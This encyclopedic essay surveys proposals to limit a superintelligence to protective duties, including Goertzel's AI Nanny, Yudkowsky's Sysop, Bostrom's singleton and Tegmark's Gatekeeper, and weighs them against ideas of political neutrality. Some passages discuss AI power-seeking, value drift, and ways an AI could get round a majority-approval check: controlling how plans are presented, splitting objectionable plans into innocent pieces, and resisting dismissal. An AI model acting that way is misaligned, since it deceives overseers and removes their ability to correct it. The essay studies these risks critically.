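# Minimal mandates for superintelligence and the search for a neutral default

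## What a minimal mandate is and why people hope it is neutral

A minimal mandate is a set of instructions that limits a very powerful artificial intelligence to a few protective functions and leaves other choices to humans. In the simplest version, the builders of an AI that could run the world tell it to prevent human extinction and the rise of a rival AI of comparable power, and otherwise to do nothing. If a laboratory assembles a pathogen that could kill everyone, the system disables the equipment. It does not act if a parliament abolishes inheritance tax, or if a country slides into a civil war that will kill a million people but does not threaten human extinction. Some versions add a time limit. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that guards humanity for a while and then gives up that role.

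The AI here is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. If it can block every rival, it is also a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could fit this definition. A singleton doesn't have to govern much. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, so quietly that people would hardly notice it day to day.

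The instruction "do nothing else" needs a baseline, the state of the world against which one judges whether an action interferes. If the system breaks a naval blockade, it interferes relative to the world with the blockade in place, but undoes an interference relative to the world a month earlier, before it began. The mandate also needs a rule for the handover, specifying when the AI gives up control and to whom. Without a handover, there is a danger of lock-in, a state in which some feature of the future can no longer change. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable", since surveillance and other security technologies could let it defeat every internal challenge.

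The case for giving one system so much power rests on coordination. Bostrom argued that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to avoid arms races in weapons that could wipe out humanity, or a race into space that uses up resources everyone might have shared. He also listed extreme inequality and undesirable paths of evolution, which a singleton could block by changing which traits succeed. Preventing these goes well beyond ensuring survival, and calling a path of evolution undesirable requires someone's standard of what is desirable.

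People who support a minimal mandate hope it can serve as a neutral default, a starting arrangement that favours no contested view of how people should live or what the future should be.

### The blueprint objection

That hope draws on an older argument in political philosophy against imposing a blueprint of the good society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society to a plan. His main reasons were that nobody can foresee the results of change on that scale, and that when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm. He preferred piecemeal reform aimed at the worst present evils, partly because people agree about those more easily than about an ideal.

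The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin had an objection that would hold even with perfect foresight. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he called the notion of a final state in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". Some great goods are incompatible, so choosing among them may bring an irreparable loss. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin observed that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, which "experts or machines" can settle. He thought that people who believe in some world-transforming event, such as the final triumph of reason, must expect all moral and political problems to become technical in this way. In a passage reprinted in Open University teaching material, he blamed the slaughter of individuals in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations above all on the belief that all the values people have held must, in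 the end, be compatible.

A superintelligence with a full set of goals looks like the most powerful blueprint anyone could devise. Human utopias have run into resistance, incompetence and rival states. Bostrom lists checks on bad states that would fail against a bad singleton: a state with a ruinous economic system can lose out to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and a more flourishing neighbour can inspire reform. A superintelligence would foresee more than any human planner, which might answer part of Popper's complaint. It would not answer Berlin's, because better prediction does not tell anyone how to rank liberty against equality when they conflict.

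One response is to have the AI work out its goals from humanity's own wishes. Yudkowsky (2004) proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Where the extrapolated wishes diverge because humanity has not yet made some decision, the AI would leave the options open and wait.

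CEV still permits an AI to steer the world in detail wherever agreement is strong enough, but Yudkowsky argued that it should require less consensus to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can now understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A minimal mandate keeps the preventive half of this scheme and drops the steering. This helps explain its appeal, since people who disagree about the ideal future can still agree to prevent disasters.

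The asymmetry depends on how much the AI rules out, which is a problem for the plain version of the mandate. Yudkowsky argued that the narrower the range of futures to be avoided, the less agreement is needed. An order to stop every rival superintelligence rules out a far wider range than an order to stop one engineered plague, including futures that many people might have chosen, so by his own reasoning it would require much broader agreement.

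### Two senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a state neutral, and their distinctions also apply to an AI with the powers of a state. A rule has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it don't assume any contested view of what makes a life good. It has neutrality of effect if it doesn't make any way of life easier or harder to pursue relative to others.

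John Rawls aimed at neutrality of justification. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from them their own conception of a good life. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that the argument for the principles they choose therefore does not depend on the truth of any such conception. To give them a basis for choosing, Rawls gave them an interest in developing two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming a conception of the good. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, quotes Rawls's hope that nobody will design basic institutions to favour a "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook. Even if that hope is met, a doctrine may still lose its followers under institutions that no one designed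 against it.

Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* uses an argument from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) to show that even the basic liberties fail this test. A boring or unpopular way of life will do worse where people are free to leave it than where the law forces them to stay. A fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals are not embarrassed by these results and offer the losers no special compensation, so Patten concludes that they recognise no general duty to equalise effects.

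A policy can pass the test of justification but fail the test of effect. Suppose a town auctions its vacant plots and lets any congregation bid. The council wants the land used and does not want to judge between faiths. Neither reason depends on which religion is true or worth practising, so the auction passes the first test. It fails the second because congregations benefit unequally. A large, wealthy church buys the plot on the central square, while forty poor families worship in a rented room. A faith that needs its own burial ground may find nothing it can afford, and one whose members pray at home never needed a plot. How serious the failure looks depends on the baseline. The auction gives nearly everyone more options than a ban on all religious building would, but it leaves poor congregations worse off than if the town had given each congregation an equal plot.

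A policy can also pass the test of effects but fail the test of reasons. If a council proclaims one faith to be the true one, and this changes nobody's prospects, the proclamation has a partisan reason but no unequal effect.

The test of justification may not be enough, because shared reasons can support plainly partisan policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a state that promotes a particular religion as a means to civil peace. Hardly anyone objects to civil peace, but the policy still favors one religion. Patten adds a further test, neutrality of treatment, which a policy passes if it accommodates rival conceptions equally, whatever its motives and results. His example is a public field that any team may book. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to it, even if too few people want to play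 cricket to make up a game. The town's auction also passes this test, but the state religion fails it. Preventing catastrophe is like civil peace in that nearly everyone accepts it as a reason and a great many restrictions might serve it.

### Whether any default is neutral

Critics make a stronger charge, that no default is neutral even in its justification. Patten quotes an early version from Thomas Nagel, who objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" on which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path unimpeded. Rudisill argues the point using what John Stuart Mill called the Calvinistic theory, which holds that all human good consists in obedience and that self-will is the one great offence. Someone who holds this view, and who thinks the good requires everybody's obedience, has no reason to make institutions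 acceptable to people in error and would regard Rawls's shared political values as the values of the heathens.

Some people would object to a protective AI. Goertzel describes people whom the AI researcher Hugo de Garis calls Cosmists, who ask why anyone should regret humanity's disappearance if the machines that succeed us are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more ethical. A mandate to prevent human extinction and block rival superintelligences is not neutral toward Cosmists, because both parts conflict with their view.

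Patten answers Nagel by conceding the premise. Neutrality, on his account, lies "downstream" of other values. The state should be neutral because people ought to have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, and he admits that this is a particular, non-neutral value. It follows that a view hostile to other people's self-determination has no claim to neutral treatment. Someone drafting a mandate could argue the same way, but would then have to name the value behind the AI's restraint, defend it to those who reject it, and give up the claim to have avoided all theories of the good.

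The weaker claim that remains is that a minimal mandate is more neutral than its rivals. These include an AI with a complete moral theory, CEV, a human world government with the same powers, and an unmanaged race in which the winner decides. The comparison is easy when one mandate's justification includes all the assumptions of the other's. For example, the case for an AI that must keep humanity alive and also spread one religion depends on every premise behind the protective mandate, plus the truth of the religion. Anyone who could accept the reasons for the larger mandate could therefore accept the reasons for the smaller one. Most comparisons are harder. An AI ordered to maximise happiness might replace humans with happier minds, so its justification does not include the premise that humans should survive. Some Cosmists could accept it, but many people who would accept the protective mandate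 could not. Deciding which of the two is more neutral would require counting the people who object or weighing the premises they object to, and either method would itself have to be justified.

Greater neutrality is not necessarily better. Perfectionists, who hold that a state may promote good ways of life, think neutrality can require giving up too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Raz's warning that strict neutrality would threaten the survival of "many cherished aspects of our culture". The same objection is stronger against an AI that could end a civil war but stands by while a million people die. Its designers would have to show that the restraint is worth those deaths, which is a value judgement.

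These disputes become definite only when someone drafts actual instructions, which requires four decisions. The first is whether the system must prevent only extinction or every existential catastrophe, a term that also covers events that permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects. The second is what counts as interference. The familiar political model is Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little more. The third is what powers to give the system. Even a few duties may require broad powers, since a system that has to catch every secret weapons laboratory must be able to look inside all of them. The fourth is what date or condition ends the AI's control and who receives that control afterward.

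## Goertzel's AI Nanny: the instructions and the argument for them

The best-known attempt to write such instructions is the AI Nanny. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in August 2011 in *H+ Magazine*, a publication of the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He expected a Singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent machines designs a more intelligent one. He thought it could bring bliss or kill everyone, and that nobody yet knew how to make it go well. The Nanny would keep the world under control while people worked that out.

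### What the Nanny could do and what it would have to do

Goertzel called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", though he meant that it would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. Chalmers classes the Nanny as greater-than-human AI in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier paper about the same subject. That class is one step below machines that exceed the cleverest people by as much as people exceed mice.

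The Nanny would have access to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a huge force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. It would hold an explicit list of goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel gave it seven goals of three kinds.

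| Kind of clause | What the Nanny must do |
|---|---|
| Protective | Stop anyone from developing a technology that could threaten its pursuit of the other goals |
| Welfare-promoting | Help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of useful goods such as food, water, housing and computers |
| Self-limiting | Avoid changing its built-in goals |
| Self-limiting | Avoid changing its own general intelligence quickly |
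| Self-limiting | Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Self-limiting | Avoid actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance |
| Self-limiting | Stay open to suggestions from intelligent, thoughtful humans that it has misread its goals |

Goertzel called this a simplified sketch and expected a real Nanny to differ from it. He worded the three clauses that begin with "avoid" as strong inhibitions, so it is unclear whether a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them.

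Only one clause is protective, and it protects the Nanny's ability to pursue its other goals. No clause mentions extinction, war or engineered plagues. The Nanny would still have to stop a laboratory from assembling a lethal pathogen, but only because of the welfare clause, which covers disease and involuntary death. If a drafter removed that clause to make the mandate minimal, the Nanny would have no stated duty to keep anybody alive.

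With that clause in place, the best-known "minimal" proposal is not minimal, because it gives the Nanny very broad duties. The Nanny would have to help end a civil war that was killing a million people, even if the war posed no threat to the species, because those deaths are involuntary. The same goes for deaths from malaria, road accidents and old age. Abolishing scarcity would also draw the Nanny into economic policy, since someone has to decide how much housing is enough and where to build it. Goertzel described the system as "powerful yet limited", but the limits apply mainly to its intelligence and its term of office.

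Goertzel and his closest critics may hardly have noticed how much the welfare clause assumes. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an AI safety research institute, began by listing beliefs he thought he and Goertzel shared. The first was that involuntary death is bad and can be avoided with the right technology. Someone who sees a natural death at ninety as part of a good life would not put that belief first.

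The welfare clause also makes a long wait easier to accept, because without it several generations would die before the Nanny stepped aside. If people learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, they might have to wait another 180. Goertzel replied that they would not die in the meantime and would be having "a pretty good time".

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. Grown children then run their own lives, but under Goertzel's instructions the Nanny hands control of the world to another AI, which is required only to be more intelligent. Humans don't have to choose or approve the successor, although the clause on majority opposition might stop the Nanny from handing over to an AI that most people feared. People would have influence mainly during the Nanny's rule, when they could study what kind of successor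 they wanted and how to build it.

The Nanny's ban on threatening technologies might cover even that research. In the comments on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about the essay, a user called jimrandomh pointed out that a better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it to take over would require research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that the ban probably covered only unauthorised or unsupervised work. If so, the Nanny would license all research into its own replacement.

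The academic version of the proposal, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel 2012, *Journal of Consciousness Studies*), adds the option of a permanent Nanny. It starts from Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs will have abandoned the effort. Building a Nanny is one way this could happen. Its designers might want to delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or "to forestall Singularity eternally". The paper explores what humanity might come to want, so it mentions the eternal version without endorsing it. The 2011 essay does not include this option and treats a permanent limit on new technology as undesirable. A LessWrong summary lists a third option, a delay until certain conditions hold, but in the essay Goertzel suggests such conditions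 only for a possible second term, if the problem is not solved in the first 200 years.

Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the paper, describes Goertzel as wanting both internal and external constraints on the design of advanced AI. The Nanny combines the two, because its own goals restrain it internally and it acts as an external restraint on every other AI project.

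### From five premises to a Nanny

Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny after rejecting several other plans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed selectively giving up dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow government agencies could enforce this as the means of destruction became cheaper. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt, but Goertzel expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see a great opportunity and carry on. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that stays friendly while it improves itself. Goertzel thought this would be the best of both worlds, but that nobody had any idea how to build it.

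His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a full-scale positive Singularity.
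5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the first four empirical and only the last normative, meaning it concerns what is desirable. He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea.

Goertzel's conclusion depends on further values, and one of them is already in a premise that he calls empirical. To judge whether a Nanny is easier to build than something that would bring about a *positive* Singularity, one has to know which Singularities are positive. Goertzel hoped for a future in which some copies of him would remain much as he is, others would merge with immensely powerful AI minds, and anyone who wished to stay an ordinary human could do so. A machine that could reliably bring all this about may well be much harder to build than a Nanny. But for a Cosmist who would welcome almost any successor more intelligent and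 creative than humans, an ordinary AI project with no special safeguards might be easier than a Nanny.

The premises also leave out how much freedom people should give up for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a Nanny and a 76% chance with one, after allowing for the risk that the Nanny itself goes wrong. If a catastrophe counts as worth nothing, the Nanny is better only if a future that includes its rule is worth more than 70/76, or about 92%, of a future without it. Someone who thinks two centuries of supervision would destroy a tenth of the future's value should therefore refuse the Nanny, while someone who puts the loss at a twentieth should accept it. Both could agree on every empirical premise and oppose permanent limits on technology.

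Goertzel's one openly normative premise counts against a Nanny that stays forever, but it does not settle their disagreement. He has to assume that 200 years is not "very long term", and he calls the number somewhat arbitrary.

The argument also has a factual gap. It is disputed whether a Nanny is easier to build than a fully friendly AI, but Chalmers thinks the comparison with ordinary AI is more urgent. An ordinary system would be much easier to build than a Nanny of the same intelligence. He expects that a more intelligent ordinary system would already exist by the time the Nanny was ready, and would make it obsolete. An enormous worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might finish the Nanny first. But if one group broke away before it was complete, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had tried to build one. Chalmers still thinks the idea deserves serious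 consideration.

Rejecting the rival plans still leaves options besides the Nanny. A month after the journal paper, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that friendly AI probably could not be guaranteed. They denied that people must therefore either throttle the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like those of a human mind) or plunge ahead recklessly, and looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely. If such methods worked well enough, the case for a Nanny would be weaker even if all five premises were true.

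### Who builds it, and whether it would stay faithful

Goertzel concedes that installing a Nanny would require something like a world government. Either one party would have to impose it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He finds both routes conceivable and expects cooperation to become easier as leaders come to see the danger.

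Some people asked Goertzel why the developers wouldn't secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He answered that anyone who suspected a secret override might capture the developers and torture them for the password, so they had good reason not to create one. This danger is a weak deterrent because honest developers would face it too, unless they could prove that no override existed, while developers with a working override could order the Nanny to protect them. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is more convincing because outsiders could inspect the design. But published research could also help a breakaway group build an unrestrained rival, which would make Chalmers's problem worse.

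Goertzel thinks that people who fear the Nanny would become a dictator wrongly assume that all intelligences share human psychology. Power corrupts people, but he sees no reason why a machine designed to pursue certain goals would replace them with selfish ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this argument applies to AIs that compete for survival with others of about the same strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors. But even without competitors, a system ordered to end disease and scarcity could do more with extra factories and computers, so it could have reason to take them from people without any change in its goals.

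The meaning of a goal may also shift over time. Jimrandomh warned that an AI's values can drift even if it never modifies itself, as the world changes and the definitions it uses to make sense of the world change too. For example, the Nanny is instructed to help abolish involuntary death. If people can copy their minds, as Goertzel hopes, it will have to decide whether deleting one copy against that copy's wishes counts as a death when the others live on. Its designers might not know what it would decide, even if the instruction's wording stayed the same for 200 years.

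Goertzel admits he has no perfect solution to the problem of misread goals. His safeguard is the instruction to listen to thoughtful humans, though he accepts that the Nanny might misread this too. He would also want some experience with the system before giving it too much power. Jimrandomh thought the safeguard looked like a security hole, because it is hard to make an AI open to good corrections without making it open to bad ones. He suggested it might work if the Nanny took advice only from a group of exceptionally good thinkers who could keep their sanity and values as they aged.

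He also found loopholes in the clause on majority opposition. Whether people object to an action often depends on how it is presented, and the Nanny could control the presentation. It could also divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or do things too complicated for people to understand. After a long period of good service, most people might trust it so much that they objected to nothing. And if someone discovered a fatal flaw just after the launch, people would be unable to undo the mistake, a possibility to which Goertzel replies only "Oops."

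Goertzel agrees with critics who call the idea odious. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, but he thinks that if governments disappeared, armed gangs would rule and would be worse. In his account, Stone Age people did not need government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government necessary and provided the means to run it. He expects more powerful technologies to make the Nanny both necessary and possible in the same way.

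This comparison supports having some authority over dangerous technology, but it gives much less support to the Nanny in particular. People can vote out many governments, and they have overthrown or fled from others. The Nanny's goals include no procedure for dismissing it. A strong majority might protest that its staying in power was itself an action they opposed, but the Nanny would decide whether they were right. Goertzel quotes Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others, but Churchill was defending a system in which voters can remove their rulers, as they had removed him in 1945.

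### The charge of despotism

A reader objected in a comment beneath the essay that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression". Before the essay appeared, the sociologist James Hughes (2010) had made a similar criticism in *Problems of Transhumanism* of Yudkowsky and other transhumanists who were willing to hand human affairs to a benevolent AI.

Hughes traces their attitude to a conflict within the Enlightenment. Liberals such as Mill held that free individuals generally know best how to pursue their own interests. Other thinkers put their hopes in enlightened despots such as Frederick II of Prussia, who promoted religious tolerance and, in Hughes's account, abolished serfdom. Such despots justified their rule by claiming to understand the people's needs better than the people did. Hughes thinks a superintelligence that works out what everyone really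 wants would rule on the same grounds. He also quotes the transhumanist Michael Anissimov, who argued in 2007 that power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons and that AIs could be immune. Goertzel later relied on nearly the same argument.

One of Hughes's examples, the "Dictatorship of the Air" in H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), is especially close to the Nanny. This world government takes power after a global war and rules benevolently for a hundred years, promoting science and eradicating religion, until people overthrow it and the state withers away. The religions do not come back merely because the dictatorship ends, so a temporary ruler can make permanent changes. Unlike people under a working Nanny, Wells's characters can end the regime themselves.

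The criticism fits some of Goertzel's language. He compares humans under the Nanny to children, and to a room full of chimps whose projects a clever person supervises. Hughes notes that defenders of colonialism also believed that supposedly primitive peoples could benefit from a period of tutelage. But Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to give people time to decide what kind of Singularity they should want, without claiming to know the answer, and it has instructions to avoid what a strong majority would oppose. The welfare clause is harder to defend this way, because it sets large aims for humanity before anyone has used that time to deliberate.

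The charge that such dreams legitimize *existing* oppression needs evidence that imagining a future machine ruler makes people more willing to obey the rulers they have now. Hughes's history doesn't provide that evidence, though it does show that rulers have justified their power by claiming superior understanding.

Hughes (2018) argues in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* that only algorithmic governance can secure the future against accelerating threats from new technology. Goertzel's diagnosis is similar, but Hughes wants the algorithms to be democratically accountable and to support bottom-up surveillance by citizens. The two men differ most over whether people should keep the power to correct the system after switching it on.

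### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel had considered ideas similar to the AI Nanny in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel 2004), which contrasted an "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother" and discussed who or what might act as steward of the Singularity. He was never enthusiastic about the Nanny proposal. In 2011 he wrote that it irritated him and that he was issuing a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms. He wanted other people to analyse it and look for something better.

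Goertzel has since argued against regulating AGI, and Daniel Faggella's podcast interview *Ben Goertzel* presents him as holding that regulation may do more harm than good. This is hard to reconcile with the Nanny, which would itself be an AI regulator with the power to stop any threatening project anywhere in the world.

The two positions are compatible if the problem lies with human regulators. In 2011 Goertzel already thought that government agencies were too slow and unsophisticated to keep up with technology, which was one of his reasons for wanting a machine to do the job. He could oppose rules written by such agencies and still favour enforcement by a wiser authority. But the Nanny would take decades to build, even on his optimistic estimate, and human institutions would have to restrain rival projects in the meantime. Chalmers's worry about a breakaway project concerns those years.

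## Other minimal mandates: the Sysop, the quiet singleton, the gatekeeper and the single-task system

The broadest duties of Goertzel's Nanny come from its welfare clause. Other writers have imagined guardians that lack such a clause or replace it with something quite different. Some of these guardians would protect every individual from every other, and one would ignore everything except the construction of a rival.

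### The Sysop

Ten years before Goertzel's essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a superintelligence that would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky called it the Sysop, after the common abbreviation for the system operator of a shared computer. An ordinary program writes to a disk by sending a request to the operating system, which carries it out if the program has permission. People would deal with physical matter through the Sysop in much the same way. Someone who disliked interference could do as he pleased with the matter he controlled and never notice the Sysop, unless he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, in which case he would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

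The Sysop would refuse to kill one person at another's request, to give anyone more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload people's minds into computers against their will. Within those rules, it would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent. It could therefore allow other superintelligences to exist, as long as they could not get around its rules.

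Yudkowsky's case for a single underlying system began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most humans live as software in independent communities called polises. He saw two dangers in that arrangement, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the better technology. If attackers do, peace lasts only until somebody creates an aggressive superintelligence, which he compared to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor (an invented figure), the chance that a hundred of them included no aggressor would be about 37%, and for five hundred it would be below 1%. If defenders have the better technology, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims behind defenses that nobody can break, in what Yudkowsky called a hell polis. A Sysop underneath all the polises would remove both dangers.

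The second danger has little to do with human survival, and including it makes the Sysop's protective duties very broad. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to intervene if anyone on Earth used a home computer to create an AI that could suffer torment. The Sysop would be present even among people who had rejected advanced technology, though he hoped it would be unobtrusive.

A system that enforces rights also needs a list of them, and Yudkowsky's suggestions show how quickly the list becomes contentious. He imagined the Sysop offering each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Uploaded people might copy themselves so fast that they became destitute within seconds. To prevent this, he suggested requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power.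 He meant only to show that the problem could be solved, but his solution combines a law of property with a law about who may have children. It would let a thrifty person have thousands of children and someone who had spent her share have none. Someone who thinks resources should go to those who need them most would reject the whole scheme.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build a Friendly AI, meaning one that benefits humans and does not harm them, rather than give an AI the Sysop as a goal. The Friendly AI would then work out whether a Sysop was a good idea. He regarded this as a question about consequences and listed claims that would count against a Sysop if true, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule. He called all the claims factual, but it is hard to see what observation could settle the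 one about moral rules. The AI would need moral views of its own to decide. Yudkowsky set no end date for the Sysop and described no handover.

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted individual rights built into the AI at the start. In his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, he wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but that after more thought he was no longer sure. The Sysop's rules closely fit his earlier view, but the proposal does not mention the Sysop, so the connection is an inference.

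Yudkowsky's main reason was that starting from individual rights is a "one-way hatch". Suppose the first superintelligence gives every individual a protected sphere that nobody may enter without permission. If nearly everyone later concludes that the programmers drew the boundaries badly, they cannot change them without entering somebody's sphere. An AI that starts from humanity's collective wishes can still adopt individual rights if people turn out to want them. Starting from individual rights would also require the programmers to decide correctly, on the first attempt and permanently, who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky worried about infants in particular. The wish that a baby should grow into a human adult belongs to its parents and may not exist in the baby's own mind, so an AI that consulted only the baby might turn it into something very powerful that never became an adult.

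Yudkowsky admitted that if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the decent minority, who would then have no vote to reverse the decision. He suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI before it started. His argument gives programmers a good reason not to make their own list of rights permanent, but it does not show that a collective starting point avoids lock-in. He kept the broader lesson, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that responsible designers do not build an AI around ideas they happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism.

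### The quiet singleton

Bostrom described a hardly noticeable singleton, which enforces a few background conditions, in a few sentences of a short note that he wrote in 2005 and published in a journal the next year. Besides guaranteeing security, it might carry out "some other minimal governmental tasks". He wanted to show that a singleton need not behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid, micromanage and expand its own powers. He was not recommending that anyone build it, so he did not say which conditions it should enforce, for how long, or who would take over from it.

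He did say that the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, might decide its goals. If they decided the quiet machine's goals, humans would be in charge throughout and it would have no control to hand over. But he did not connect the two ideas, and they fit together awkwardly, because voters can hardly supervise enforcement they do not notice.

A singleton with such a small role would also have to give up at least some of the advantages that Bostrom claimed for singletons in general. The quiet version could plausibly prevent arms races, since that is a matter of security. Preventing the race into space, which Bostrom expected based on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would require control over who may settle where and how much they may use. Preventing extreme inequality would require a standard of fairness. Blocking harmful evolution would require changing which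 traits help people to leave descendants, and few people would call that a background condition.

The main danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", with none of the outside checks that can limit the damage when a single country fails. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself.

This would help with some mistakes. If one member society adopted a ruinous economic system, its people could see that their neighbours were doing better. But it would not help with mistakes in the rules that the singleton enforces everywhere. If the singleton wrongly blocked a line of medical research as too dangerous, no society could show the others what the research would have achieved. Even if people discovered the error some other way, they would have no outside power to turn to.

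### The Gatekeeper and the Protector God

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a guardian with a much more definite job in *Life 3.0* (2017), which includes twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In one, a superintelligence called the Gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It has no duty to cure disease, stop murders or divide up the Solar System. Of these proposals, it comes closest to the mandate to prevent a rival and otherwise do nothing, though it has no duty even to prevent human extinction from other causes.

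People under the Gatekeeper would have plenty of robots with slightly less than human intelligence, and some people would merge with machines. But technological progress would be "forever stymied". Banning one invention could have this effect because much research makes minds more capable or computing cheaper, which brings the forbidden invention closer. There may also be technologies that humans could never develop without superintelligent help. The Gatekeeper might be able to invent them, but its goal gives it no reason to.

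This sacrifice could defeat the purpose of the mandate, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, read Bostrom as counting anything short of the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk. By that standard, the Gatekeeper would cause the kind of loss that a protective AI is supposed to prevent. Turchin and his colleagues themselves regard a world in which a ban on advanced AI holds as acceptable, though less good than one that enjoys the benefits of AI.

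A guardian could avoid some of the stagnation by waiting longer before it acted. Turchin and colleagues describe Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from being created, and a reactive one, which only limits the danger they pose. The Gatekeeper is proactive, while the Sysop is closer to reactive because it would let people become superintelligent and restrain them only if they tried to break its rules. A reactive guardian permits much more progress, but it has to stay stronger than every mind it allows to develop.

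Tegmark's Protector God is unobtrusive in a different way. In Conn's summary, it is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful, and it maximises human happiness while intervening only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

Suppose a ferry with three hundred passengers has a crack in its hull. The Gatekeeper would let it sink, since no superintelligence is involved. The Sysop would presumably rescue anyone who asked. The Protector God might arrange for an engineer to happen to notice the crack the night before, and the passengers would never know they had been in danger. If it could not save them without revealing itself, it might let them drown.

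The Protector God hides its actions, but its mandate is not small. To maximise happiness, it would need a view of what happiness is and how to compare one person's with another's. Almost any human decision could give it a reason to intervene. It also protects people's feeling of control, which they can have even while something else directs their lives. Someone who turned down a job after a series of coincidences it had arranged would feel that the choice was hers. The Gatekeeper, by contrast, would openly restrict people in one area and leave their other decisions alone.

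### A guard that cannot improve itself

The guardian might not have to be a superintelligence at all. Turchin and colleagues use Goertzel's name, AI Nanny, for a system of global control that prevents the creation of dangerous AIs and does not improve itself. They describe four levels:

1. A worldwide surveillance system with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI.
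2. A large international system that draws its ability from stored knowledge and data. One variant is an "AI king", a human mind uploaded to fast hardware and charged with stopping other AIs.
3. An "AI police" made up of many narrow systems.
4. Goertzel's original Nanny, which they think would be as hard to control as any other powerful AI.

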